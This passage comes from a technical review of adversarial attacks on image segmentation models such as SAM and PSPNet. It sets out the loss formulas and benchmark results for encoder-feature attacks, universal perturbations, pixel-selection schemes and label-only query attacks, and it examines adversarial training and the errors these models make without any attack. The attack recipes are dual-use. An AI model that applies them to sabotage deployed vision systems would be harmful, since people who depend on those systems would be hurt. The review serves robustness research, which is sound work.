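An attacker can avoid clicks altogether by attacking SAM's image encoder, as the Region-Guided Attack does. Croce and Hein (2023), in *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, used the simplest version. With *φ* for the encoder, their attack looks for the perturbation that moves the features as far as possible from the original ones:

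$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The attack requires neither a target nor a segmentation. It lowered SAM-H's mIoU from 59.86% to 16.71% at a perturbation bound of 1/255, and to 7.33% at 8/255, when each object was prompted with one click near its middle. The test covered 589 masks in 100 images from ADE20K, a collection of annotated everyday scenes.

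In the pictures, SAM often responded to a box prompt with an almost empty mask or a mask of everything in the box except the object. Some masks extended beyond the box. In the mode that segments the whole image, SAM usually left large areas without a mask.

Two variants had a different side effect: they produced many very small masks. One used a single perturbation for all images, and the other computed many of its steps on random crops of the image. Croce and Hein note that the small masks from the single perturbation did not correspond to any object. They did not count the fragments, but their pictures show that an attack without a map can also fill an image with them. This weakens the case that the Region-Guided Attack's map causes the splitting seen in its example images.

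### Imitating a deformed photograph

*Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation* presents an attack, UAD, that also alters the encoder's features but pushes them toward a target. UAD is meant to protect artists and photographers by letting them publish images that others cannot easily segment with SAM.

UAD first creates a distorted version of the photograph. It assigns every pixel an arrow that says how far and in which direction the pixel moves. The arrows can have fractional lengths, and the method blends neighbouring pixels to fill in the result. This makes the distorted image a smooth function of the arrows, so the attacker can compute gradients and adjust the arrows step by step. The adjustment minimises

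$$L = L_D + \lambda_C L_C + \lambda_F L_F$$

- *L<sub>D</sub>* is the structural similarity between the distorted image and the original. Lowering it makes the distortion stronger.
- *L<sub>C</sub>* keeps neighbouring arrows alike, so that textures and parts of objects remain recognisable.
- *L<sub>F</sub>* measures how far the distorted image's features are from those the attacker can reach within the noise bound. To estimate this, the method runs a short trial attack of four steps each time it updates the arrows.

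A single set of arrows soon stopped producing stronger distortions, so the attack computes several distorted versions of the photograph and combines patches from each. The resulting target looks like a collage of shifted and warped pieces.

In the second stage, UAD perturbs the original photograph so that its features resemble those of the collage. If the squares in the Region-Guided Attack's loss formula are a misprint, UAD uses the same loss with *λ* = 1 and the collage in place of the map. UAD minimises this loss, which supports the view that the plus sign in the Region-Guided Attack's update is an error.

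The two attacks therefore differ mainly in how they make the target and in the random changes they apply. UAD never uses SAM to segment the image. Its target keeps the photograph's textures, and the trial attack adjusts the target towards features that a faint perturbation can produce. The Region-Guided Attack does not check whether the perturbation can imitate its map. But its map depends on the size of each region, whereas no term in UAD's loss depends on size.

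The researchers compared UAD with other attacks on the 1,000 photographs that Liu and colleagues later used, also with SAM-B as the source model and a bound of 8/255. The prompts were clicks and boxes. The figures are percentages.

| Attack | Method | mIoU: SAM-B | ASR@50: SAM-B | mIoU: SAM-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-SAM with many clicks | removes the masks | 68.07 | 24.10 | 78.71 |
| TAP | pushes the features away | 63.49 | 29.69 | 77.36 |
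| AA | imitates another image | 61.06 | 32.48 | 72.87 |
| UAD | imitates a deformed photograph | 51.53 | 43.89 | 68.96 |

Attacks with a target did better here, especially on SAM-H. But the first two attacks did far worse than other researchers' attacks based on the same ideas. *Attack-SAM* reports an overlap of 10% with 400 clicks, and Croce and Hein reached 17% with an eighth of the noise. The tests used different images and prompts, and boxes may be harder to attack than clicks. Croce and Hein also took 100 steps instead of 40, with a method that adapts the step size. The table is therefore better evidence of how well attacks transfer between models than of how much damage an attack without a target can do to the model it was computed for.

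One picture suggests that the masks of SAM-like models can follow the shapes in the collage. After an attack with a bound of 12/255, the text prompt "Marble" made FastSAM select an area that was background in the original image but part of a marble statue in the collage. The researchers do not report how often this happens or how much the new masks overlap with the shapes in the collage.

### One perturbation for every image

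Universal perturbations, which Metzen and colleagues used on street scenes, also work against SAM. In *DarkSAM*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2024) computed them from 100 images and tested them on 2,000 others. Their attack runs SAM with random prompts, merges the resulting masks into one foreground, and pushes the foreground scores below zero and the background scores above zero. It also concentrates the noise in fine texture, because earlier research found that SAM relies more on texture than on shape.

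On SA-1B, the pattern lowered the mIoU from 77.21% to 0.14% with click prompts and from 89.41% to 5.19% with box prompts. A pattern computed on street scenes still lowered the mIoU with click prompts to 22.11%.

If the attack fully achieved the objective set by its loss, SAM would return a mask of everything except the object, although the paper's subtitle describes the goal as making SAM "segment nothing". For a small object, that mask would cover almost the whole image. An empty mask and an inverted one both have an IoU of zero with the object, so we cannot tell from the score which of the two SAM returned.

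SAM 2, which also segments video, resists these attacks much better. In a video, the user marks an object in the first frame, and the model follows it using stored features from earlier frames. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Vanish into Thin Air*, found that DarkSAM reduced SAM's score on two video datasets by 98% but SAM 2's by only 22%. They attribute the difference mainly to the stored prompt and the memory of earlier frames.

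Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the smallest version of SAM 2 still kept an mIoU of 53% to 64% when DarkSAM attacked single frames, where the model has no earlier frames to draw on. SAM 2's different encoder and training data probably contribute, as the researchers also suggest.

The UAP-SAM2 attack aims to turn object pixels into background, move the features away from those of the original frame, and make the features of successive frames unlike each other so that the memory becomes misleading. For the attack to work, the loss for the first aim has to fall and the losses for the other two have to rise, but the paper's formula, as printed, adds all three. The paper also describes pushing pixels "near the decision boundary" into the background. These are pixels with scores close to zero, which often lie along a mask's edge, but the attack does not select them by position.

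UAP-SAM2 reduced mIoU to between 34% and 42% on three video datasets, using click prompts and one perturbation for all videos with a bound of 10/255. Without an attack, the average mIoU was above 76%. UAD, the tested attack most similar to the Region-Guided Attack, reduced mIoU to between 49% and 54% after the researchers adapted it to use a single perturbation. UAP-SAM2's lead over older attacks is less consistent on single images, where two of them did more damage with box prompts on frames from one dataset.

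Attackers can also remove a mask in SAM 3 by targeting its detector. When a user types a phrase, the detector first estimates the probability that the named object is present. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvPCS, an attack that pushes this probability towards 1%, both for the whole image and for each candidate object. AdvPCS repeats this for phrases, clicks and boxes, and picks the prompts hardest to attack.

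On images from SA-CO, the dataset built for SAM 3, AdvPCS lowered the average mIoU with text prompts from 78.42% to 3.96% across SAM 3, SAM 3.1 and a smaller model called EfficientSAM3. SAM 3 alone fell from 87.54% to 0.07%, while EfficientSAM3 still scored 11.19%. With box prompts on images from three other datasets, the models' average mIoU after the attack was 19% to 25%. Zhou and colleagues found boxes harder to attack, possibly because a box already gives the model the object's location, and gave them five times the weight in part of the loss.

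The large drop with text prompts is weak evidence about boundaries, because if the detector finds no dog, the model returns no dog mask, even if it could have outlined the dog accurately.

### Which attacks control a region's extent?

| Attack | Guide | Wrong mask it seeks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Attack-SAM*, removal | known or sampled clicks | none | overlap |
| *Attack-SAM*, enlargement | a known click | the whole image | example picture |
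| *Attack-SAM*, chosen shapes | a target mask | the target mask | example pictures |
| Shen and colleagues | a grid of clicks | none for one object | overlap |
| Croce and Hein | the original features | any useless mask | overlap, pictures of fragments |
| UAD | a deformed photograph | shifted or broken shapes | overlap, example pictures |
| DarkSAM | SAM's masks for random prompts | object and background swapped | overlap |
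| UAP-SAM2 | object masks and features of other frames | none for the object | overlap |
| AdvPCS | the detector's presence scores | none for the object | overlap |

Only the attack with a target mask lets the attacker specify where a region should end. It could resize a region gradually if the attacker used a dilated or eroded copy of SAM's own mask as the target, much as Bortsova and colleagues did with organs. UAD and the Region-Guided Attack set a layout for the features to match, but neither checks whether SAM's masks follow it. The remaining attacks either don't control the size of the wrong mask or try to reduce it to zero.

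## Which pixels should an attack choose when the model's own prediction is its guide?

Some attacks use the model's prediction only to decide which pixels to concentrate on, without specifying a target output. Those covered here all target semantic segmentation, so they try to cause wrong labels but don't aim for a particular size or shape of the mislabeled region.

In most of these attacks, choosing a pixel means including its loss in the attack's objective. The noise still covers the whole image, so it can also change the predicted labels of pixels that the attack did not choose.

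Across the experiments, attacks work better when they ignore pixels that are already firmly misclassified and keep targeting pixels that have only just become misclassified. It is less clear whether to attack uncertain or confident pixels first.

### SegPGD and RP-PGD

SegPGD, from 2022, separates pixels the model classifies correctly from those it gets wrong, and gives the wrong ones the weight *λ* = (*t* − 1)/(2*T*) in step *t* of *T*. In a 100-step attack, wrong pixels have zero weight at first, about a third the weight of correct ones at the halfway point, and almost the same weight at the end. Gu and colleagues also tried two curved schedules, which worked about as well, and fixed weights, which worked less well.

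This split treats two kinds of wrong pixel alike. A pixel that was wrong before the attack will almost certainly stay wrong, whereas one that flipped a moment ago may flip back. Zhang, Shi and colleagues, in *RP-PGD*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, measured the first kind. Over 100 steps of PGD, less than 1% of the initially wrong pixels returned to the correct class. They therefore use each pixel's history to divide the image into three regions:

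- **True Region:** pixels that were correct in the original image and have been correct at every step so far.
- **Boundary Region:** pixels that were correct in the original image but have been wrong at some step. They stay in this region even if they flip back.
- **False Region:** pixels that were wrong before the attack.

The "boundary" in Boundary Region is the decision boundary, where the model's predicted class changes. A pixel in this region can lie in the middle of a car, and the method does not compute the pixel's distance from the car's edge.

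With *ℓ* for the cross-entropy loss of a pixel, the region loss at step *i* of *N* is

$$L_R = \frac{1}{HW}\Big(\lambda_1\sum_{\text{True}} \ell + \lambda_2\sum_{\text{Boundary}} \ell + \lambda_3\sum_{\text{False}} \ell\Big), \qquad \lambda_1 = \frac{2N-i}{2N},\;\; \lambda_2=\frac{i-1}{2N},\;\; \lambda_3=\frac{1}{2N}$$

where *H* and *W* are the image's height and width. The True Region matters most because only its pixels can add new errors. The Boundary Region gains weight as it fills up, so that the attack does not lose the errors it has made.

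SegPGD also gives wrong pixels the weight *λ*₂, so RP-PGD gives a newly flipped pixel no more weight than SegPGD does. If the pixel flips back, RP-PGD gives it less weight than SegPGD, because SegPGD would count it as correct again. RP-PGD differs mainly in that it almost ignores pixels that were wrong from the start.

A second loss term acts on the model's features. For each class, the attack averages the features of the True Region pixels that the model assigns to that class. This average is the class's prototype. The attack then makes the prototypes of different classes more alike, to make the classes harder for the model to separate. The full loss is 0.75 times the region loss plus 0.25 times the prototype term.

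Zhang and colleagues tested the parts separately with 100-step attacks on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 object classes and a background class. They attacked two networks, PSPNet and DeepLabv3, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. The figures are mIoU in per cent, and lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Parts of the loss | PSPNet, standard | PSPNet, adversarially trained | DeepLabv3, standard | DeepLabv3, adversarially trained |
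|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2.65 | 13.37 | 3.26 | 13.59 |
| True, Boundary | 0.65 | 10.06 | 0.54 | 10.47 |
| True, False | 2.97 | 12.84 | 3.02 | 13.38 |
| True, Boundary, False | 0.61 | 9.83 | 0.51 | 10.35 |
| Prototypes only | 8.74 | 26.17 | 7.57 | 25.09 |
| All regions and prototypes | 0.48 | 7.69 | 0.34 | 8.30 |

Adding the Boundary Region to the True Region lowers mIoU by about 3 points on the trained models, while adding the False Region changes it little. The standard models' mIoU is close to zero in nearly every row, so the trained models give the more useful comparison.

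Weighting the Boundary Region too heavily weakens the attack. With fixed weights of 0.6 for the Boundary Region and 0.2 for each of the other regions, standard PSPNet kept an mIoU of 6.84%, higher than when the attack ignored the Boundary Region.

### EroSeg: from uncertain to stable pixels

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, choose among the correct pixels by confidence. A pixel's confidence is the largest probability the model gives to any class there:

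$$c_{i,j} = \max_{c}\, p_c^{(i,j)}$$

Their attack, EroSeg, starts with pixels that the model classifies correctly with a confidence below 0.8. It then raises this threshold at every step *t*:

$$\tau_t = 1 - (1-\tau_0)\,e^{-\beta t}, \qquad \tau_0 = 0.8,\;\; \beta = 0.8$$

The growth factor *β* controls how quickly the attack moves on to more confident pixels. When *β* is 0.8, the threshold reaches 0.91 after one step, 0.96 after two and 0.98 after three.

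The "erosion" in the title means this spread from uncertain to stable pixels, not the erosion that shrinks a mask. Song and colleagues say the attack spreads to neighbouring pixels, but the formula doesn't include distances or neighbours. The attack therefore spreads across the image only where confidence happens to rise from an object's edge towards its interior.

Two preliminary tests, reported as charts, motivated the design. In the first, attacking only correctly classified pixels with a confidence of 1 had little effect, while attacking the less confident ones did much more damage. This difference may be due as much to the loss as to the pixels. When the model gives the correct class a probability of nearly 1, the gradient of cross-entropy is nearly zero, so an attack restricted to such pixels has little gradient to follow. A loss with a useful gradient there might have flipped more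 of them.

In the second test, an attack on foreground pixels lowered mIoU more than an attack on the whole image. Song and colleagues attribute this to the foreground's important content and its closeness to object edges. A simpler explanation is that mIoU weights every class equally, and in Pascal VOC the background is only one of 21 classes but often fills much of the picture. An attack on the foreground targets the other 20 classes, and every foreground pixel misclassified as background also lowers the background's IoU.

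EroSeg therefore gives foreground pixels a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3. It counts every class except class 0 as foreground, which makes sense for Pascal VOC, where class 0 is the background. But class 0 is road in the usual Cityscapes numbering, and the paper does not explain what counts as background there.

On Pascal VOC, EroSeg did more damage than PGD, SegPGD, RP-PGD and a related attack called CosPGD at every tested number of steps from 3 to 50. After ten steps, the mIoU was below 3%, which means the attack had destroyed the segmentation rather than trimmed the regions.

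### Uncertain or confident pixels first?

*Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Maag and Fischer, 2023) tested the value of uncertainty more directly, in an earlier experiment that compared two changes to existing attacks. One gave more weight to pixels with high entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. The other dropped every pixel the model assigned to a wrong class with a probability of at least 75%.

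Dropping the confidently wrong pixels avoids wasted effort, and it generally worked better on both datasets. Combining the two changes brought no further gain. Dropping these pixels also beat an older method that concentrates on weak pixels, those with a small certified radius, whose class is guaranteed to stay the same only under small changes to the image. On PSPNet, the share of wrong pixels rose from 82.5% to 99.7% under one noise limit and from 59.9% to 86.5% under another.

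Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, start at the opposite end from EroSeg. They analyse the problem that SegPGD also addresses, the pull of wrong pixels on the gradient of plain cross-entropy. If *p* is the probability of the correct class, the squared length of a pixel's gradient with respect to the model's class scores is at most (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)². It is therefore close to zero for confident correct pixels and can be large for wrong ones. Their loss corrects this with a parameter *q*:

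$$L_q(p) = \frac{1-p^{1-q}}{1-q}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_q}{\partial p} = p^{1-q}\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial p}$$

The factor *p*^(1 − *q*) scales the ordinary cross-entropy gradient. At *q* = 0, it equals *p*, so a pixel with *p* = 0.9 keeps 90% of its gradient and one with *p* = 0.01 keeps only 1%. Matyasko and colleagues estimate that the attack concentrates most on pixels with

$$p^{\star} = \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

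This gives 0.8 for *q* = −3 and 0.5 for *q* = 0. The value approaches zero as *q* approaches 1, where the loss becomes plain cross-entropy. The attack starts with a negative *q* and raises it to 1, so it focuses first on pixels the model classifies correctly with high confidence, and later on those with lower confidence.

TsallisPGD had a better average rank than five other attacks, including SegPGD and CosPGD, in a comparison on three datasets with 300 steps per attack. The comparison did not include EroSeg or RP-PGD. No fixed value of *q* was best for every dataset, network and noise bound.

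The two orders may both work because both attacks put little or no weight on firmly wrong pixels early in the attack, which may matter more than the order. EroSeg selects only correct pixels, and TsallisPGD gives firmly wrong ones almost no weight until late in the attack. EroSeg's order also matters only briefly, since after three steps the threshold excludes only pixels with a confidence above 0.98. Running both orders with the same loss, number of steps and treatment of wrong pixels would settle the question.

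### Are edge pixels weak because they lie at an edge?

Song and colleagues write that pixels near object boundaries, in complex textures and on small objects are easier to disturb. But they select pixels by confidence, and none of their experiments separates the effect of confidence from that of position. They also describe RP-PGD as working along the boundaries of targets, and so confuse the edge of an object with the decision boundary.

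The two often coincide. Near an edge, the patch of image behind each prediction contains two classes, and the model may divide its probability between them. A formula that Maag and Fischer give for a linear model makes the relation more precise. With *p₁* as the probability of the predicted class and *p₂* as that of another class, the smallest change that flips the pixel from one to the other has the size

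$$d = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\big\|\nabla_x (p_1 - p_2)\big\|_2}$$

The numerator is the model's lead for the predicted class, and the denominator measures how quickly that lead changes when the image changes. Neural networks are not linear, so the formula is only a guide, but it shows two reasons why a pixel at an edge might be weak. The lead may be small there, which is the confidence explanation. Or the lead may be more sensitive to small changes in the image, in which case edge pixels would be weaker than their confidence suggests.

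Comparing pixels with equal leads would show whether position matters separately from the lead. Suppose the model is equally unsure about a pixel on the outline of a sofa and one in the middle of its patterned cover. If the same noise flips both equally often, position adds nothing. The test should leave out the narrow band where human annotators disagree, because the "correct" class there is partly arbitrary.

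Until someone runs this test, low confidence is a better explanation than a weakness specific to edges. A small lead is easier to overturn anywhere in the image, and none of these results requires a separate weakness at edges. But low confidence is only a rough guide to which pixels an attack should choose, since weighting pixels by entropy helped less than dropping lost pixels.

Segmentation models often make mistakes at edges even without an attacker, so an attack that starts with uncertain pixels may begin by shifting the outlines of segments. Stopping EroSeg after one or two steps might therefore leave regions slightly too small or too large. Song and colleagues report only mIoU, which does not measure whether regions shrank or grew.

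### Training models on attacked images

EroSeg is mainly intended for adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images so that it resists similar attacks later. This is also an important purpose of SegPGD and RP-PGD. *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (Xu, Zhao and Jia, 2020) introduced DDCAT, a forerunner of EroSeg and RP-PGD, to limit how much such training reduces accuracy on clean images.

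The standard adversarial training that DDCAT builds on uses batches that are half clean images and half images attacked in three small steps. DDCAT adds a rule for sorting the pixels of the clean images. Pixels where the attack changes the model's prediction have the "boundary property" and go to an auxiliary branch of the network. The main branch learns from the remaining clean pixels and all the attacked ones. A third branch learns to predict which pixels should go to the auxiliary branch. As training proceeds, the attack changes the prediction at fewer pixels, so almost all clean pixels end up in the main branch, which is the only branch used after training.

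On Pascal VOC, DDCAT recovered most of the accuracy on clean images that PSPNet lost with standard adversarial training, and it also improved resistance to attack. PSPNet's mIoU on clean images was 76.9% without adversarial training, 74.3% with standard adversarial training and 76.0% with DDCAT. Under a six-step attack, the three models scored 5.4%, 27.9% and 33.8%.

The released DDCAT models were less resistant to attack than they had seemed. When Gu and colleagues attacked them with 100 steps of PGD, PSPNet's score on Pascal VOC fell to 10.5%. A model they had trained on three-step SegPGD examples scored 14.5%.

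Training on RP-PGD examples brought a further gain. The table shows the mIoU percentages Zhang and colleagues report for clean images and, after the slash, under 100 steps of white-box PGD. The number after each method is the number of attack steps during training.

| Training examples | PSPNet, Pascal VOC | PSPNet, Cityscapes | DeepLabv3, Pascal VOC | DeepLabv3, Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
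| Clean images only | 76.64 / 3.37 | 73.98 / 0.27 | 77.36 / 2.85 | 73.82 / 0.44 |
| PGD, 3 | 74.51 / 13.89 | 71.28 / 3.95 | 75.03 / 16.91 | 71.45 / 6.74 |
| SegPGD, 3 | 75.38 / 14.49 | 71.01 / 13.04 | 75.01 / 18.24 | 71.04 / 15.23 |
| RP-PGD, 3 | 75.17 / 18.69 | 71.58 / 18.57 | 75.20 / 22.84 | 71.25 / 22.70 |
| PGD, 7 | 74.99 / 16.97 | 69.85 / 22.80 | 73.45 / 19.10 | 69.91 / 21.24 |
| SegPGD, 7 | 74.45 / 19.23 | 70.21 / 23.13 | 74.46 / 23.09 | 69.93 / 25.31 |
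| RP-PGD, 7 | 74.93 / 23.14 | 70.08 / 26.04 | 74.01 / 28.10 | 69.67 / 29.87 |

With seven steps, RP-PGD training adds 3 to 5 points over SegPGD training. On clean images, it scores 2 to 4 points lower than ordinary training. Even the best model loses more than half of its clean score under attack.

Zhang and colleagues say they averaged seven runs of each experiment, but their PGD and SegPGD results for PSPNet match those of Gu and colleagues to the second decimal, so they apparently copied these results. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, because part of it could come from differences in code or training.

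The PGD test also overstates how robust the models are. Zhang and colleagues attacked DeepLabv3 with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained PSPNet. On Pascal VOC, the DeepLabv3 trained on three-step RP-PGD examples scored 15.1% under transferred RP-PGD perturbations, compared with 22.8% under PGD with full access to the model. An attacker with full access could have used the same perturbations, so the model's worst-case score is at most 15.1%.

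EroSeg's advantage over RP-PGD is smaller. Song and colleagues trained both networks on both datasets with three and seven attack steps, then tested them with PGD at 10 and 20 steps and with the older Carlini-Wagner attack. Models trained on EroSeg examples scored highest in all 24 comparisons, averaging 30.9% after three-step training and 34.0% after seven-step training. Song and colleagues compare these scores with averages of 28.7% and 31.5% across four existing methods. But RP-PGD alone averages 29.8% and 32.7%, so EroSeg leads it by only 1.1 and 1.3 points.

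Retraining the same model could produce differences of that size. Xu and colleagues trained their models twice and found standard deviations of up to 4 points under the six-step attack. Song and colleagues report no repeated runs. EroSeg's consistent lead counts in its favour, although the 24 scores come from only eight trained models. The strongest test used 20 steps, which can be too few to show how vulnerable a model is. Gu and colleagues found that a PSPNet trained on three-step PGD examples kept 17.3% on Cityscapes after 20 steps and 4.0% after 100.

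Training on EroSeg examples lowered scores on clean images by 3 to 7 points with three-step examples and by 5 to 10 points with seven-step examples. The clean scores were still slightly higher than with RP-PGD examples in the same experiments. The drops look much larger than those in the RP-PGD paper, but Song and colleagues' versions of the rival methods also did much worse on clean images. Their PSPNet trained on seven-step RP-PGD examples scored 62% on clean Pascal VOC images, compared with 75% in the original paper, so absolute scores from the two papers are not comparable.

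### Searching class regions with labels alone

An attacker without access to gradients can still use the prediction to limit the search. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker can submit images and receives only the predicted class of each pixel. The attack changes a small number of input pixels, but it sets each of their colour channels to 0 or 255, so the changes may be visible.

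SegPAR first submits the original image to the model and makes a fixed mask for each class in the output. For each class, a small network picks pixels inside the mask and chooses their colours, learning from the labels the model returns. Its predecessor, RFPAR, searched the whole image at once and tended to concentrate its queries on a few easy regions.

Song, Go and colleagues also changed the reward the network learns from. The old reward counted every pixel whose label had changed since the previous step, even if it had returned to its original class. The new one adds a point for each newly wrong pixel and subtracts one for each pixel that flips back. The change addresses the same problem as RP-PGD's Boundary Region.

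The test used 100 validation images from each dataset and allowed 1,000 queries per image. These are the results on Cityscapes, with mIoU in per cent:

| Model | Clean | RFPAR | SegPAR | Pixels SegPAR changed | Queries SegPAR used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3 | 79.8 | 17.6 | 10.1 | 3.33% | 993 |
| PSPNet | 79.3 | 15.3 | 5.7 | 3.53% | 919 |
| SegFormer | 80.2 | 56.6 | 34.1 | 3.96% | 960 |
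| SETR | 78.0 | 52.7 | 48.1 | 3.89% | 940 |

SegFormer and SETR, which use transformers, resisted the attack much better than the two convolutional networks. On Pascal VOC, where the researchers tested only the convolutional networks, SegPAR lowered mIoU from 86% to 24% with about 680 queries per image.

Class regions help the attack most on street scenes. On Cityscapes, the new reward alone made RFPAR weaker against DeepLabv3, raising mIoU from 17.6% to 21.0%. SegPAR, which combines the reward with class regions, lowered mIoU to 10.1%. On Pascal VOC, the reward alone lowered mIoU from 46.6% to 27.7%, and SegPAR lowered it to 23.8%. Pascal VOC photographs often contain only a few classes, so dividing them by class may narrow the search less.

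Adversarial training with faint noise also partly protected models against these drastic changes. Under SegPAR, a PSPNet trained with DDCAT kept 40.5% on Cityscapes, compared with 5.7% for the ordinary model, and 38.2% on Pascal VOC, compared with 24.0%. Song, Go and colleagues suspect that the search is harder on Cityscapes because its images have a higher resolution. Standard adversarial training, which does not sort pixels as DDCAT does, protected PSPNet almost as well, with 38.4% on Cityscapes and 33.2% on Pascal VOC.

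## What do these attacks reveal about the errors segmentation models make anyway?

If noise too faint to see makes a model split a region or move an edge, the model was presumably close to that error already. A shadow or an unusual texture might then cause the same error without an attacker.

Segmentation models split, merge and misplace regions on ordinary images as well as under attack, and they seem to do worse on small objects in both cases. But how easily an attack causes an error is a poor guide to how often the error occurs on ordinary images. When SAM 3 has to find objects by name, it mostly fails by misnaming or missing whole objects, which has little to do with edges.

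### Close errors and likely errors

An attack shows that some small change to the image produces an error. Ordinary changes of the same size may almost never produce it, as a simplified linear model illustrates. Suppose a pixel's score depends on *n* input values, with gradient *g*. An attacker with bound *ε* can choose the sign of every change so that all the effects add up, whereas the effects of random changes of +*ε* or −*ε* mostly cancel out:

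$$\text{largest change under attack} = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1, \qquad \text{typical random change} = \epsilon\,\|g\|_2$$

If all *n* gradient values are about equally large, an attack can move the score about √*n* times as far as random noise of the same strength. In the chest X-ray network that Bortsova and colleagues attacked, each output pixel depended on 184 by 184 input pixels, so this ratio would be about 184. The ratio is smaller for a network that relies much more on a few inputs than on the others, but it usually remains large.

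SAM is also more sensitive to adversarial changes than to camera noise. Croce and Hein severely damaged its masks by changing colour values by at most 1/255. Camera noise in ordinary photographs often changes these values by more, but does not damage the masks as badly.

Shadows, camouflage and bad weather change many pixels in a coordinated way, unlike random noise. Experiments are needed to determine whether they cause the same errors as attacks.

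### Whole objects lost or misnamed

*TAG* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines how SAM 3 fails on unattacked images of everyday scenes (ADE20K), street scenes (Cityscapes) and aerial views (iSAID) when it receives only class names. The paper treats each connected patch of one class as an object, and counts an object as failed if fewer than half of its pixels received the correct label.

| Dataset | Objects | Failed objects | Mean share of wrong pixels in failed objects | Median IoU of the other objects |
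|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | 40,740 | 40% | 93.6% | 77.9% |
| Cityscapes | 46,490 | 41% | 94.5% | 71.7% |
| iSAID | 229,354 | 57% | 98.5% | 70.2% |

The objects a model gets wrong are usually wrong throughout, not just along their edges. In one example, SAM 3 outlined a cushion with an IoU of 93.2% but labeled it a pillow. Keeping SAM 3's regions and giving them the correct class names raised mIoU on ADE20K by 47.2 points. Supplying perfect regions while keeping SAM 3's own class scores lowered accuracy on that dataset.

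Zhu and colleagues conclude that SAM 3's main problem is recognising what is in the image, and that it outlines recognised objects accurately. The first conclusion is well supported. The second is weaker because their measurements miss several errors of extent:

- Touching objects of the same class can count as one object, which hides merging.
- A small cushion that disappears into the mask of a sofa counts as a recognition failure, although the two regions have merged.
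- The IoU of a recognised object covers only a box 10 pixels larger than the object on each side, which cuts off most of an oversized mask.
- The boundary score they report alongside IoU tolerates errors of up to 5 pixels, and an object can have as few as 20 pixels in total. Cheng and colleagues found that scores of this type ignore serious errors on objects not much larger than the tolerance.

Even with these gaps, a median IoU of 70% to 78% allows considerable errors in a segment's size. For a disc with a radius of 50 pixels, an IoU of 72% corresponds to a predicted edge about 8 pixels inside the true one.

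These results apply to text prompts. Clicks and boxes don't require the user to name the object, so the most common failure in this study cannot occur in the same form. The results are therefore more relevant to attacks on SAM 3's detector than to the Region-Guided Attack.

Other designs have a different balance of errors. *SPiXSeg* (2026) describes a language model that finds an object from a phrase by selecting superpixels, which are small clusters of similar neighbouring pixels. Superpixels do not follow object edges exactly, and this alone lowers IoU by 11.1 points. The model's own errors lower it by another 7.0 points, of which 3.9 come from choosing the wrong object or missing it and 2.2 from missing or extra pieces. Edge errors therefore lower IoU more than recognition errors do here, mainly because the superpixels are coarse.

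### Incomplete, oversized and split masks

Developers of recent models also publish pictures of typical failures. *SAM-R1* (2025) shows a mask that covers only a small part of a fence, and another that covers a whole car when the user asked for its hood. The main failure in *IP-SAM* (2026) is a mask that misses part of an object because the object looks almost the same as its background. *OVS-DINO* (2026) reports trouble with small objects, thin structures and edges, where the model tends to smooth away detail. These examples show that such errors occur without an attacker, but they don't show how often.

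The terms in such reports can be misleading. *SAM-R1* calls the car example "over-segmentation", although nothing was split. *G4Seg* (2025) uses the word for any mask that includes background, and "under-segmentation" for any mask that misses part of the object. Comparing these errors with the effects of attacks requires finer categories. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for finding the conditions under which a model fails, lists boundary errors, incomplete masks, splitting and merging separately.

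Zhang, Konz and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Limits of Segmentation Foundation Models*, studied splitting in more detail. SAM does badly on densely branching objects, with an IoU of about 5% on retinal blood vessels and 20% on roads in satellite images. The researchers suspected that SAM mistakes such objects for textures. Most of the patches that SAM's encoder processes on these objects contain mainly edges and little interior, so the encoder might respond to each edge separately and break up the object.

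To test this, they measured the share of an object's pixels that lie close to its outline. With *F* for the object's pixels and *C* for those within a few pixels of the background, this contour pixel rate is

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \frac{|C|}{|F|}$$

In one experiment, researchers cut shapes out of vessel and road masks, filled each shape and its background with different textures, and gave the models a tight box as a prompt. To reduce the influence of any single texture, they tested each shape with seven pairs of textures and took a majority vote over the resulting masks. Across versions of SAM, SAM 2 and HQ-SAM, the average rank correlation between the contour pixel rate and IoU was −0.92, where −1 would mean that a higher rate always goes with a lower score. Fine-tuning the models on difficult examples did not solve the problem.

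Part of this correlation follows from how IoU works. If both edges of a long strip of width *w* move inward by *t* pixels, its IoU with the original is 1 − 2*t*/*w*. A two-pixel shift therefore lowers the IoU to 0.9 for a strip 40 pixels wide and to 0.5 for a strip 8 pixels wide. Shapes with many contour pixels would score lower even if SAM placed every edge equally well. The example masks do get worse as the branches get denser, but counting the pieces would show much more directly whether SAM splits these objects.

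Zhang and colleagues also found that SAM does worse when an object's texture resembles that of its surroundings. *Segment Anything Is Not Always Perfect* (2023) had earlier reported similar problems with low contrast and with small or irregular objects.

Texture may be the best link between these ordinary errors and attacks. DarkSAM's noise exploits SAM's reliance on texture, and if SAM also mistakes branches for texture, both failures could have the same cause. One could test this by checking whether DarkSAM's noise disrupts segmentation most for objects whose texture already resembles the background's.

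### Edge errors that ordinary scores hide

Published scores may understate how often models make ordinary edge errors on large objects. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, Mask R-CNN, a widely used instance segmentation model, drew a blobby outline around a horse, but its mask still had an IoU of 89%. Two models designed to improve edges drew visibly better outlines but raised the IoU by only 3% and 8%.

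Such scores also influence what researchers work on. Between 2015 and 2019, the standard score for instance segmentation on the COCO dataset rose by 86% of its starting value, but few of the papers behind this progress dealt with edge quality.

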